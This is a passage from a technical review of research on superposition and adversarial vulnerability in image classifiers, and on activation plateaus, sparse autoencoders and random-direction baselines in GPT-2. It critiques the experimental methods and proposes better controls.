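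| Bottleneck dimensions | Clean accuracy | Budget 0.001 | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.05 | Budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54 | 96.0 | 61.7 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 67 | 97.4 | 69.6 | 6.7 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 76 | 97.9 | 77.0 | 9.3 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 81 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 10.5 | 0.2 |

At a budget of 0.01, the attack turns 38% of the narrowest network's correct answers into errors, compared with 18% of the widest network's, a ratio of about two. The ratio is also about two at 0.001. At 0.05 it is nearly one (95% against 90%), and at 0.1 hardly any correct answers are left in any network. Because of this floor effect, only the smaller budgets are of much use for studying the bottleneck.

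A second set of attacks limits the L2 norm of the change and gives the same ordering. But these attacks seem to have missed many adversarial examples. At an L2 budget of 5, the ten-dimensional network keeps 42.7% of its correct answers. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by 0.05 gives an L2 norm of only about 2.8. An L2 attacker with a budget of 5 could therefore make the same changes as the pixel-limited attack at 0.05, which leaves the network with 10.5% of its correct answers. If both attacks used the same pixel scale, the 42.7% score is at least 32 points too high, and differences between networks at the larger L2 budgets may reflect failures in the attack's search.

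### Overlapping classes and shrinking margins

A narrow bottleneck forces the class vectors to overlap, which in the last layer is largely the same as bringing the classes closer together. Suppose ten class vectors of length 1 are evenly spaced around a circle, 36 degrees apart, and an image's hidden activation lies on its own class vector. The activation is then 0.31 from the boundary with a neighbouring class. With ten class vectors at right angles, the distance is 0.71, so an attacker has to move the activation more than twice as far.

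The even circle is close to what the networks learned. In a revised version of the experiment, Stevinson and colleagues later measured the average overlap between class vectors, ignoring signs, and found 0.61 with two dimensions and 0.12 with ten. Ten evenly spaced vectors in two dimensions have an average overlap of 0.61, and ten vectors as far apart as possible in ten dimensions have 0.11. The measured overlap thus follows almost entirely from the number of classes and dimensions. As expected, a replication with ResNet-50, a larger image classifier with steadier clean accuracy, showed the same trend in overlap.

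A more serious problem is that the bottleneck discards evidence. The frozen body may separate cats from trucks along many directions, but a two-dimensional bottleneck can pass on only two. Any classifier with less evidence will tend to decide by smaller margins, whether or not its features overlap. Dividing by clean accuracy doesn't correct for this, and may introduce an opposite bias, since the images a weak classifier still gets right are probably the easy ones.

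Scoring all four networks only on the images they all classify correctly would remove the second problem. To address the first, an experimenter could keep ten dimensions and lower the clean accuracy to 54% another way, such as by adding noise to the body's output. If that network were as fragile as the one with two dimensions, lost evidence would be enough to explain the fragility.

A variant from the first version might work better still. Stevinson and colleagues took a vision transformer pretrained on about 14 million other images, fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 and added the bottleneck. Accuracy was near 100%, and the class vectors were about evenly spaced, but their order around the bottleneck varied randomly between training runs. In the ordinary networks, classes that look alike end up as neighbours, so an attack that turns a cat into a dog could succeed because of the overlap or because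 cats resemble dogs. If attacks on the fine-tuned networks succeeded more often between whichever classes happened to be neighbours, neither resemblance nor low accuracy could explain it.

### The ten-dimensional network is vulnerable too

The toy classifier with as many dimensions as classes was almost impossible to attack, but the matching vision transformer misclassified 90% of the images it had previously classified correctly at an attack budget of 0.05. Part of this difference comes from scoring, because the toy experiment recomputed the true class after each attack. However, small pixel changes rarely turn a photograph of a cat into one of a truck, so most of the transformer's failures are real errors.

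This is probably because the bottleneck controls only the last step. The body has 12 layers and a width of 384, and it may hold thousands of overlapping features. It may also be fragile for reasons unrelated to overlap, as the addition network partly was. The experiment can't distinguish between these causes because the body is the same whichever bottleneck follows it. It estimates how much vulnerability crowding at the last layer adds to what the body already has. At a budget of 0.01, the damage to the reference is nearly half the damage to the narrowest network, and at 0.05 the two are almost equal.

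The revised paper weakens the comparison further. Stevinson and colleagues now train the body and the bottleneck together, which raises clean accuracy at every width.

| Bottleneck dimensions | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7 | 11.5 | 19.6 |
| 3 | 79.0 | 12.9 | 16.3 |
| 5 | 87.4 | 13.4 | 15.3 |
| 10 | 89.3 | 13.8 | 15.5 |

The last column uses the same normalisation as the first version. By that score the narrowest network is the most robust, although all four are so close to the floor that the order means little. By raw accuracy the widest network still comes first, by 2.3 points. Whether crowding appears to make an image classifier easier to attack therefore depends on which score is used. Smaller attack budgets might separate the networks more clearly.

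### Does the attack have the predicted shape?

The revised version of *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* now bases its argument on the structure of attacks instead of their success rate. Its plain-language summary describes finding "the same fingerprints" in realistic classifiers as in the toy models. In one example, an attack that changes a classification from truck to car also lowers the score for horse and raises the score for ship.

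To measure this, Stevinson and colleagues compute two lists for each successful attack from class s to class t. For the first, they use the gradient of each class score to estimate how far the pixel change δ moves that score. The second contains the overlap of each class vector with dₜ − dₛ, the target's vector minus the source's. They exclude the source and target classes from both lists and correlate the remaining values.

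| Dimensions divided by classes | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| STL-10 (10 classes) | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The correlations fall as the bottleneck widens, as predicted. Much of that fall is built into the measure, however. The score of class c is the dot product of its vector with the hidden activation, so if the attack moves the hidden activation by Δh, the two lists are approximately

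d_c·Δh and d_c·(dₜ − dₛ)

for each class c. With evenly spread class vectors, and before dropping the source and target, the correlation between them is just the cosine of the angle between Δh and dₜ − dₛ. In two dimensions, random directions that merely point to the correct side of the boundary have an average cosine of 0.64. With ten classes in ten dimensions the figure is about 0.27. A high correlation is therefore much easier to get in a narrow network.

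The low value at the other end is also nearly guaranteed. If ten class vectors are as far apart as possible, every remaining class overlaps equally with the source and the target, so the second list is all zeros and any small deviations are close to noise. The experiment could have disproved the claim that PGD, working through 12 nonlinear layers, moves the hidden activation roughly toward the target's vector, but the correlation of 0.89 suggests that it does. A fairer number would be how much that correlation exceeds the one produced by random changes that flip the prediction.

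Stevinson and colleagues also removed the bottleneck and increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Stronger decay concentrated the network's 384-dimensional representation in fewer directions. The number needed to capture 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that ordinary regularisation may accidentally create vulnerabilities.

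That claim goes beyond the evidence, because the correlation describes the shape of successful attacks, not how often they succeed. Weight decay and an explicit bottleneck also don't match well as ways of reducing dimensions. The correlation is 0.68 with nine effective dimensions under weight decay, but only 0.59 with an explicit bottleneck of five. Nine dimensions are enough to keep ten classes as far apart as possible, so weight decay must be doing more than limiting the space available to them.

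### Autoencoder error in robust ResNet-18 networks

Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition in an image classifier, so they changed robustness and looked for an effect on superposition, as in the second half of their toy study. They used ResNet-18 networks that another group had trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. One had ordinary training, and the others had adversarial training with L2 attacks of size 1, 3 and 5. The ordinary network is the reference and is expected to have the most superposition, unlike the toy reference, which was expected to have the least.

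Gorton and Lewis used the error of sparse autoencoders as a substitute for features per dimension. Their main type, TopK, can use only a fixed number of learned directions at a time, here 8, 16 or 32. They give three reasons why more superposition should raise its error: there are more features to learn, more of them are active on a typical image, and when features are packed tightly, the autoencoder confuses a strong feature with its neighbours or leaves out weak ones.

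At all three settings, the more robust networks consistently had lower autoencoder error. Gorton and Lewis take this as evidence that robustness reduces superposition. The only alternative they see is that some other change lowered the error, and they "don't have any hypotheses for what that could be". They add in a footnote that a theory deserves credit for predicting a surprising result even if someone later finds another explanation for it.

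Their method already deals with one such change, but at least two others remain. Squared error depends on the size of the activations, which differed between networks, so they used the mean and standard deviation of each network's activations to rescale them before training the autoencoder.

A TopK autoencoder's error depends partly on how many features are active at once. The toy model with twenty antipodal pairs in twenty dimensions always has two features per dimension. At a density of 0.5, about 15 of its 20 hidden dimensions are active on a typical input, so an autoencoder with eight directions has to drop about seven. At a density of 0.25, about nine are active and it drops only one, so the error falls sharply although the model's weights haven't changed. Adversarial training could have a similar effect on a classifier if it made features respond to fewer images.

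The second is how the variance is distributed. Two 512-dimensional layers can differ in this way even if neither has any superposition. In one, 90% of the variance might lie along 32 directions, and an autoencoder with 32 active directions can recover that share. In the other, the values in each dimension might be normally distributed with equal variance, so the 32 largest values account for only about a third of the total. Rescaling each channel does not remove this difference. A robust network that ignores fine texture might well have activations of the first, simpler kind.

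Neither explanation has been shown to be true, and both could operate alongside a real fall in superposition. But they weaken the footnote's claim, since anyone who expected robust networks to discard detail would also have predicted a lower error. Two more baselines would help. A network trained on images with random noise of the same size as the attacks would show how much any disturbance simplifies the activations. An ordinary network whose clean accuracy was lowered to match the robust network's would show the effect of keeping less information. Gorton and Lewis could also have calibrated the method on their own toy models, where they knew the true amount of superposition before and after adversarial training.

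### More active features under attack

Gorton and Lewis then used autoencoders to count active features on clean and attacked images, averaging over 100,000 images per condition. If attacks work through overlap, they should activate many features that the image doesn't contain.

| Stage of the network | Clean | One-step attack | PGD | PGD divided by clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 | 1.1 |
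| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 | 1.3 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 | 1.2 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 | 1.4 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 | 2.8 |

The effects of the two attacks differ more in later stages. In the last stage, PGD activates 2.8 times as many features as clean images do, while the one-step attack increases the number of active features by less than 2%. Gorton and Lewis suggest that an iterative attack can better exploit interference that accumulates through the layers.

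That fits the idea of compounding, but the one-step result is harder to reconcile with it. A one-step attack often fools an undefended classifier. If it did so here on most images, attacks can succeed without activating more features at the last stage, and the surge in active features under PGD would be a side effect of pushing much further than needed to fool the classifier. If the one-step attack mostly failed, both columns would fit the superposition account. The share of images on which each attack fooled the classifier would show which case holds.

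In the first convolution, the weaker attack activates more features, probably because it changes every pixel by the full amount. Feature counts in early layers may therefore reflect the size of the disturbance and have little to do with interference. The autoencoders were also trained on clean activations, so they may need many weakly active features to represent an unfamiliar one. Random noise of equal size would be the natural baseline. Stevinson and colleagues include it in preliminary autoencoder experiments on their vision transformer, where they compare original, attacked and noisy images.

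### Counting effective features

Bereska and colleagues also use sparse autoencoders, but they look at how the network divides its activity among the learned features and not at the error. For a layer with N neurons, they proceed as follows:

1. They train an autoencoder with 4N possible features on the layer's activations.
2. They run many images through it and add up the size of each feature's activation over all of them.
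3. They divide each total by the sum of all the totals, which gives a share pᵢ for each feature.
4. They compute the entropy of the shares, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is highest when all the shares are equal.
5. They take F = e^H as the number of effective features and ψ = F/N as the amount of superposition.

F is the number of equally used features that would have the same entropy. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the number of neurons the layer would need to avoid interference, so a value of ψ above 1 means superposition. For example, if a layer has two neurons and the autoencoder finds four equally used features, F is 4 and ψ is 2.

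| Shares of total activation | Entropy H | Effective features F | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1.39 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 40%, 40%, 10%, 10% | 1.19 | 3.30 | 1.65 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.17 | 1.18 | 0.59 |

The measure has a clear advantage over features per dimension, because doubling all the feature activations leaves the shares unchanged. But the example also shows its main weakness as a proxy. The four feature directions could be identical in every row, with the same overlaps and the same opportunities for an attacker. The rows differ only in how much the features are used, yet the layer in the last row counts as having no superposition.

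Bereska and colleagues tested the measure on 100 toy models that compress 20 features into five neurons. Its values from the autoencoders correlated at 0.94 with the values computed directly from the toy weights. Features per dimension, applied to the autoencoder's weights, gave values between 0.1 and 0.7, well below the expected 1 to 4. The measure's results also held when they enlarged the autoencoder, provided its sparsity penalty was strong enough. With a weak penalty, the count kept growing because the autoencoder split single features into ever finer pieces.

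These are good checks for networks with standard training. They don't show whether the measure stays accurate after adversarial training, which could change both the number of features and how evenly the network uses them.

### When adversarial training adds features

Adversarial training can raise or lower the number of effective features. Bereska and colleagues found gains in easy tasks and wide networks, which they call the abundance regime, and losses in hard tasks and narrow networks, which they call the scarcity regime. On images of handwritten digits, networks with a single layer of eight neurons lost features regardless of the number of classes, while those with 512 neurons gained features even with ten classes. On images of clothing, which are harder to classify, the effect shifted toward loss.

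There were exceptions to the general pattern. With three classes, mild adversarial training added features and stronger training removed them. Some two-class networks had fewer features than three-class ones. Bereska and colleagues list these results as unexplained.

In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, the middle layers changed little, and the late layers grew to as many as four times their original number. The late growth disappeared when the network had a quarter of its usual width. Bereska and colleagues suggest that attackers can easily exploit the simple image statistics in early layers, so the network has to prune features there but can safely elaborate the more abstract ones in later layers.

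They say these results contradict the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability, since the networks became more robust while their number of features increased. There are several reasons to be careful about this conclusion.

The fourfold growth in F may not be growth in superposition. An autoencoder with 4N features can't give an F above 4N, so a layer whose F quadrupled must have started at N or below. By the paper's definition, that layer had no superposition before adversarial training. A rise from N/4 to N would also be fourfold, and would end exactly where superposition begins. Because the comparisons are ratios to the ordinary network, we can't tell from them which layers passed that threshold. If F is not a literal count, the ratios measure a change in feature diversity, not necessarily in overlap.

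The fitted trends also mix the effect of adversarial training with the effect of attacked images. To estimate how the count changes with the strength of adversarial training, Bereska and colleagues pool measurements on clean and attacked images. The data for networks with ordinary training come only from clean images, while half the data for the others come from attacked images. Gorton and Lewis found that attacks alone can nearly triple the number of active features in an ordinary network, so some of the measured increase could come from the attacks rather than the training. The plots show clean and attacked images separately, and fitting trends to the clean ones alone would isolate the effect of training.

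Finally, the paper gives no robust accuracies. PGD training usually improves robustness, so the claim is plausible for the wide networks, but less so for the smallest ones. A network with eight neurons might fail to learn under a strong attack and give nearly the same answer for every image. It would then have few effective features and no useful robustness, a result that would look like the scarcity regime.

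Another experiment in the same paper can serve as a baseline without an attacker. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, reduced effective features by up to 50% on a set of logic puzzles, and narrow networks again lost the most. Narrow networks may therefore lose features under adversarial training as a general response to pressure on capacity. Training the image classifiers with enough dropout to lower clean accuracy as much as adversarial training does would show how much of the feature loss is specific to attacks.

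### Do the two autoencoder studies disagree?

| | Gorton and Lewis | Bereska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | ResNet-18 | Small networks, and ResNet-18 at several widths |
| Task | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, up to 10 classes |
| Proxy | Autoencoder error with a fixed number of active features | Evenness of activity over all features |
| Reference | The same network without adversarial training | The same network without adversarial training |
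| Effect of adversarial training | Lower error | More or fewer effective features, depending on task, width and layer |

Both results could be true. Telling 1,000 classes apart is hard for a fairly small network like ResNet-18, so Bereska and colleagues would expect adversarial training to remove features there. Gorton and Lewis interpret their lower error the same way. The only conflict would then be with the general claim that robustness always reduces superposition.

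The proxies can also disagree about a single pair of networks. Suppose network A stores 200 features in 100 neurons and uses four at a time, while network B gives each of 100 features its own neuron and uses 40 at a time. If each network uses all its features equally, A has about 200 effective features and B has 100, which correctly identifies A as the one with superposition. A TopK autoencoder limited to eight active features could reconstruct A's activations almost perfectly. With the same limit, an autoencoder whose dictionary is B's true features would lose 80% of the squared length when the active features are equally strong, so ranking the networks by autoencoder error would wrongly identify B as the one with superposition.

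The entropy measure fails in other cases, such as when a network keeps the same overlapping features but uses them less evenly. Neither proxy directly measures the overlap, which is what an attacker exploits.

### An experiment that could decide between them

The easiest step would be to calibrate both proxies on toy models with and without adversarial training. The copying model alone would not be enough, because its input limits the features it can gain. Adversarial training could add features to a toy classifier that has spare dimensions and several redundant clues to each class. If a proxy moved in the wrong direction in these models, researchers should not trust it in larger ones.

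The next study should apply both proxies to the same image classifiers, with the same autoencoder settings and clean images. It should include the four ImageNet networks from Gorton and Lewis and the CIFAR-10 networks of different widths from Bereska and colleagues, and report each network's clean and robust accuracy. If the earlier studies disagree only because they used different networks, both proxies should indicate less superposition in the robust ImageNet networks and more in the wide CIFAR-10 ones. If autoencoder error fell in the wide CIFAR-10 networks while the number of effective features rose, the disagreement would come from the proxies.

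Even complete agreement would not show that superposition makes image classifiers vulnerable, because in both studies the experimenters changed robustness and observed the features. Bereska and colleagues propose instead to limit superposition through the architecture and then measure robustness. They also suggest training one autoencoder jointly on an ordinary network and its robust counterpart to find out whether the robust network adds new features or replaces fragile ones.

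A joint autoencoder would allow a more direct test. An experimenter could take a wide network that gained features through adversarial training, remove those features from its activations, and attack it again. The baseline would be the same network with equally active older features removed instead. If removing the new features lowered robust accuracy much more than removing the older ones, the new features would be part of the defence, and a simple count of features could not predict vulnerability. If robust accuracy stayed the same or rose, the network would have become robust despite the new features, and the finding that seems to contradict the superposition account would be compatible with it.

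## Testing a toy-model prediction in GPT-2: the choice of random direction

Researchers also use toy models to make predictions about language models. Tests of these predictions often use a random perturbation as the baseline instead of a second network. In 2024, researchers tested one prediction on GPT-2, a small language model, by pushing its hidden activations in various directions. Whether a direction looked special depended largely on how they sampled the random directions they compared it with. Calculations below without a named source are this report's own.

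### Why a network might need error correction

Hänni, Mendel, Vaintrob and Chan argued in 2024 that a network computing in superposition must suppress interference while preserving real features, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) explain in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. One way to do this is to treat every readout below some threshold as zero.

Suppose a network has 768 dimensions, 20,000 features with random directions of length 1, and a threshold of 0.1 on each feature's readout. A change along one feature's direction crosses that feature's threshold at a length of 0.1. A change in a random direction moves a typical readout by 0.036 per unit of length, and even the most affected of the 20,000 readouts doesn't cross its threshold until the change reaches a length of about 0.7. Changes along a feature should therefore affect the output at shorter lengths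 than random changes, which should have almost no effect while they are small.

### Plateaus around real activations

Stefan Heimersheim's interim report *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024) tested both predictions on the smallest GPT-2 model. Heimersheim ran ten-token texts through the model and changed the last token's activation near the start of the network, either by a straight step or by a rotation that kept the activation's length constant. The report mainly used KL divergence to measure how far the change moved the model's next-token probabilities.

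The KL divergence barely rose around real activations until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. Heimersheim called this flat region an activation plateau. The plateau is wide, since a 40-degree rotation moves an activation by 68% of its length. For comparison, Heimersheim drew artificial activations from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real ones, and the KL divergence rose immediately around those.

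Heimersheim conceded that this might only show that GPT-2 behaves strangely on unfamiliar activations. The plateaus are at least not a fixed property of the architecture, since *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) found that similar stable regions emerge during training and become more defined in larger models.

Testing the other prediction required feature directions, which were unknown, so Heimersheim instead used the difference between the original activation and one from an unrelated text, on the theory that this difference would concentrate the change in a few hundred features. Changes in these directions left the plateau earlier than changes toward artificial activations.

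In the threshold example, the predicted effect would be small with this substitute. If the difference between two activations consists of 200 equally strong features, the first readout crosses its threshold at a length of about 0.6, compared with 0.7 for a random direction. The gap would be larger if a few features were much stronger than the rest.

### Uniform and matched random directions

The simplest way to choose a random direction is isotropic sampling, in which every direction is equally likely. The alternative is to sample with the same covariance as real activations, so that directions in which activations vary a lot are drawn more often. Heimersheim found that isotropic directions affected GPT-2 much less than covariance-matched ones and rejected isotropic directions as a baseline.

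A two-dimensional example shows why this matters. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 along the horizontal axis and 1 along the vertical axis, and the rest of the network uses only the horizontal value. The effect of a change of length 1 is then the size of its horizontal component. Suppose also that a candidate feature direction lies 20 degrees from the horizontal axis.

| Direction of the change | Average effect | Candidate's effect divided by this |
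|---|---|---|
| Candidate feature | 0.94 | 1.0 |
| Isotropic random | 0.64 | 1.5 |
| Covariance-matched random | 0.94 | 1.0 |

The candidate looks 50% stronger than chance against the isotropic baseline but exactly average against the matched one. The isotropic comparison shows only that the candidate lies near the axis along which activations vary. The matched baseline is stricter here because the network uses that axis. If the network relied on the vertical value instead, the matched baseline would be the weaker control.

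The problem grows with the number of dimensions. If a model with 768 dimensions used only 20 of them, an isotropic change would have 16% of its length in those 20. A change of the same length entirely within those 20 would have six times the effect. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the effect, so it would be 38 times as high.

### Sparse autoencoders against a stronger baseline

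Two studies from early 2024 used isotropic random directions to evaluate sparse autoencoders. Wes Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, replaced GPT-2's activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions of them. In the residual stream, the running total that the layers add to, this raised the KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as replacing them with random points at the same distance from the originals. The autoencoder's errors therefore seemed unusually harmful.

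Gurnee listed a poor baseline as one possible explanation, because many of the dimensions that isotropic noise changes might be ones the model doesn't use. This explanation doesn't require extreme assumptions. If the autoencoder's error lay entirely in dimensions the model uses, and KL divergence grew with the square of the change, a random change with 22% to 45% of its squared length in those dimensions would produce the ratios.

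Commenters on Gurnee's post disagreed about the cause. One thought the result might be a sign of error correction in superposition, because the autoencoder's errors would be concentrated in a few features while random noise would fall below the threshold. Gurnee replied that, if so, the reconstructions should always do much worse than random points, but many were about average. Another commenter thought the uneven variation of activations explained the result.

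In Anthropic's April 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Jack Lindsey tested individual autoencoder features in a four-layer language model by setting each feature's activation to zero or doubling it, then comparing the increase in the model's loss with the effect of other changes. Lindsey called the isotropic control "arguably" weak and also tried a stronger one. Lindsey tentatively concluded that the features have an unusually large influence on the output.

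*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) revisited these results with two better baselines. One was the difference between two artificial activations with matched covariance. The other was the difference between two real activations, neither of which was the one being changed. Against these baselines, the autoencoder's errors no longer looked unusually harmful on average, although the results varied by layer. Every set of autoencoder features tested had more effect than isotropic directions, but some had less than the matched baseline, as in the two-dimensional example.

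Lee and Heimersheim also found a flaw in Heimersheim's earlier comparison. A step from the original activation toward another one adds some of the new activation and removes some of the original. If the two activations have equal length and are at right angles, half of the step's squared length comes from removing the original. Steps that included this removal had more effect than steps that didn't. Once they left out the removal, real and artificial activations gave almost the same result. Heimersheim then added a note to the 2024 report expressing less confidence in the sensitive-directions result.

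The flaw affects straight steps but not rotations. A rotation depends only on the part of the direction perpendicular to the original activation, and subtracting the original leaves that part unchanged. Heimersheim had seen the same ordering under rotation, so subtracting the original can't be the whole explanation. Lee and Heimersheim tested only straight steps, and repeating their comparison with rotations would show how much of the effect remains.

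### Later controls

Later work gives more reason to doubt that isotropic noise is a good stand-in for autoencoder errors. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector.

*Finding features in transformers* (2026) compared several directions with random differences between real activations in three newer language models. Autoencoder features mostly behaved like the random directions. Contrastive directions, such as the average difference between matched English and Mandarin prompts, still stood out against this stricter baseline, leaving the plateau at much smaller angles.

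Some studies of steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations, still use isotropic controls. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) calls its isotropic directions a suitable control because they are nearly at right angles to the direction under study, with cosines of about 0 ± 0.02. In a model with 2,560 dimensions, the cosine between an isotropic direction and any given direction has a standard deviation of about 0.02, so the small cosines are little evidence that the control is suitable.

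*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) also used random directions that disrupted the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the steering direction did. This controls directly for the possibility that the model ignores most random changes. The steering direction still did much better at producing the intended behaviour.

A control can also be too similar to the candidate. *SteerCheck* (2026) includes control directions made by randomly flipping the signs of the differences between paired prompts before averaging them. If every pair had the same difference, these controls would always point in the original direction or its opposite, so a tie with them would not show that the original direction was ordinary.

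### Chan's objection and Heimersheim's reply

Lawrence Chan, a co-author of the theory that motivated the experiment, commented on Heimersheim's report that "we don't need superposition to explain any of these results". Chan thought that two ordinary facts were enough:

- **Correct behaviour:** The model does well on normal text, where many small variations in the input shouldn't change the answer. Similar inputs produce similar activations, so a model that answers them correctly must have plateaus around real activations. Nothing in training requires plateaus around artificial ones.
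- **Linear features:** The model reads information along particular directions. In a space with many dimensions, a random change is nearly at right angles to each of them and hardly affects any readout, while a change along one of them affects it strongly.

A network with a separate dimension for every feature could satisfy both conditions. Chan therefore saw the results mainly as a check that the measurements work.

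Heimersheim agreed that the experiments can't distinguish a model with superposition from one without it, and said they were meant to test for error correction. But Heimersheim thought correct behaviour describes what the model achieves without explaining how. If the last steps of the network merely hid the changes, perturbing a late layer should have given similar results, but in a quick test on the twelfth layer, the difference between real and random directions disappeared. Heimersheim argued that some process in the intervening layers must therefore shrink small changes, though it need not be the one in the superposition theory.

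Both points seem right. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, later located much of the process in GPT-2 Large. The plateaus became flatter with each layer. Holding the outputs of the multilayer perceptrons constant removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant changed them little. This partly answers Heimersheim's question about how the model produces the plateaus, but it does not answer Chan's objection, since a perceptron can suppress small changes with or without superposition.

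### Comparing features with their mixtures

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim designed a test that avoids much of the baseline problem. They pushed an activation along two directions separately and then along mixtures of them, and recorded where each change left the plateau. If error correction protects individual features, a mixture should have to go further, because it is only partly aligned with each feature. They fitted the results with

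(a/a₁)^p + (b/a₂)^p = 1

where a₁ and a₂ are the sizes of change needed along each direction alone, and a and b are the parts of the mixed change along those directions. When p is 2, mixtures have no disadvantage. When p is higher, an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long as a change along one of them.

| Directions | Mean p | Extra length needed by an equal mixture |
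|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 6.2% |
| Most active autoencoder features | 2.28 | 4.3% |
| Found by maximising the downstream effect | 2.21 | 3.3% |
| Random differences between activations | 2.05 | 0.8% |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 0.5% |

The two kinds of random direction give nearly the same result because the formula scales each direction by its own sensitivity. This scaling also explains how autoencoder features can differ from random directions here, even though they were usually no more sensitive than random directions in the earlier comparison. Contrastive directions had an average p above 2 in all six language models tested.

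The effect is small, however, and doesn't require superposition. If a network gave each feature its own dimension and ignored any value below a threshold, an equal mixture of two features would have to be 41% longer than a change along one to cross the threshold, which corresponds to an infinite p. A network without superposition could therefore pass this test more clearly than any of the language models did.

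Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked their method on a toy network with 4, 8 or 16 features per neuron and found values of p between 3 and 3.4 for the true features. A version with one feature per neuron would have provided the missing reference model. They acknowledge that plateaus might reflect some other learned robustness, or a mechanism that returns unusual activations to the region where real ones lie.

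### What a shared prediction is worth

A confirmed prediction supports one account over another only to the extent that it was less likely under the other. Suppose plateaus have a probability of 95% under the superposition account and 90% under Chan's account. If the two accounts started out equally credible, finding plateaus raises the probability of the superposition account from 50% to just 51.4%. The result counts much more against a third account under which plateaus had a probability of only 10%.

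The experiment was still worth running, because finding no plateaus would have been a serious problem for a theory that requires error correction. Heimersheim also predicted that plateaus would remain around real activations after adding or removing a few autoencoder features. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) tested a harder case, activations composed of autoencoder features, and found that they lacked the plateaus around real activations, even when the features had realistic statistics. Either the autoencoder's features aren't the ones the model protects, or a realistic activation needs more than the right mix of features. The result makes Heimersheim's prediction less likely but doesn't refute it, since lightly edited real activations might still have plateaus.

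Counting the protected directions would be a better test of superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested 33 contrastive directions in a model with 3,584 dimensions, which could easily hold them all at right angles. If researchers found more than 3,584 distinct directions that each stood out from their mixtures, a network with one dimension per feature could not explain the result. They would also need to show that the directions were features, because preliminary searches for high values of p turned up directions that didn't otherwise behave like features.
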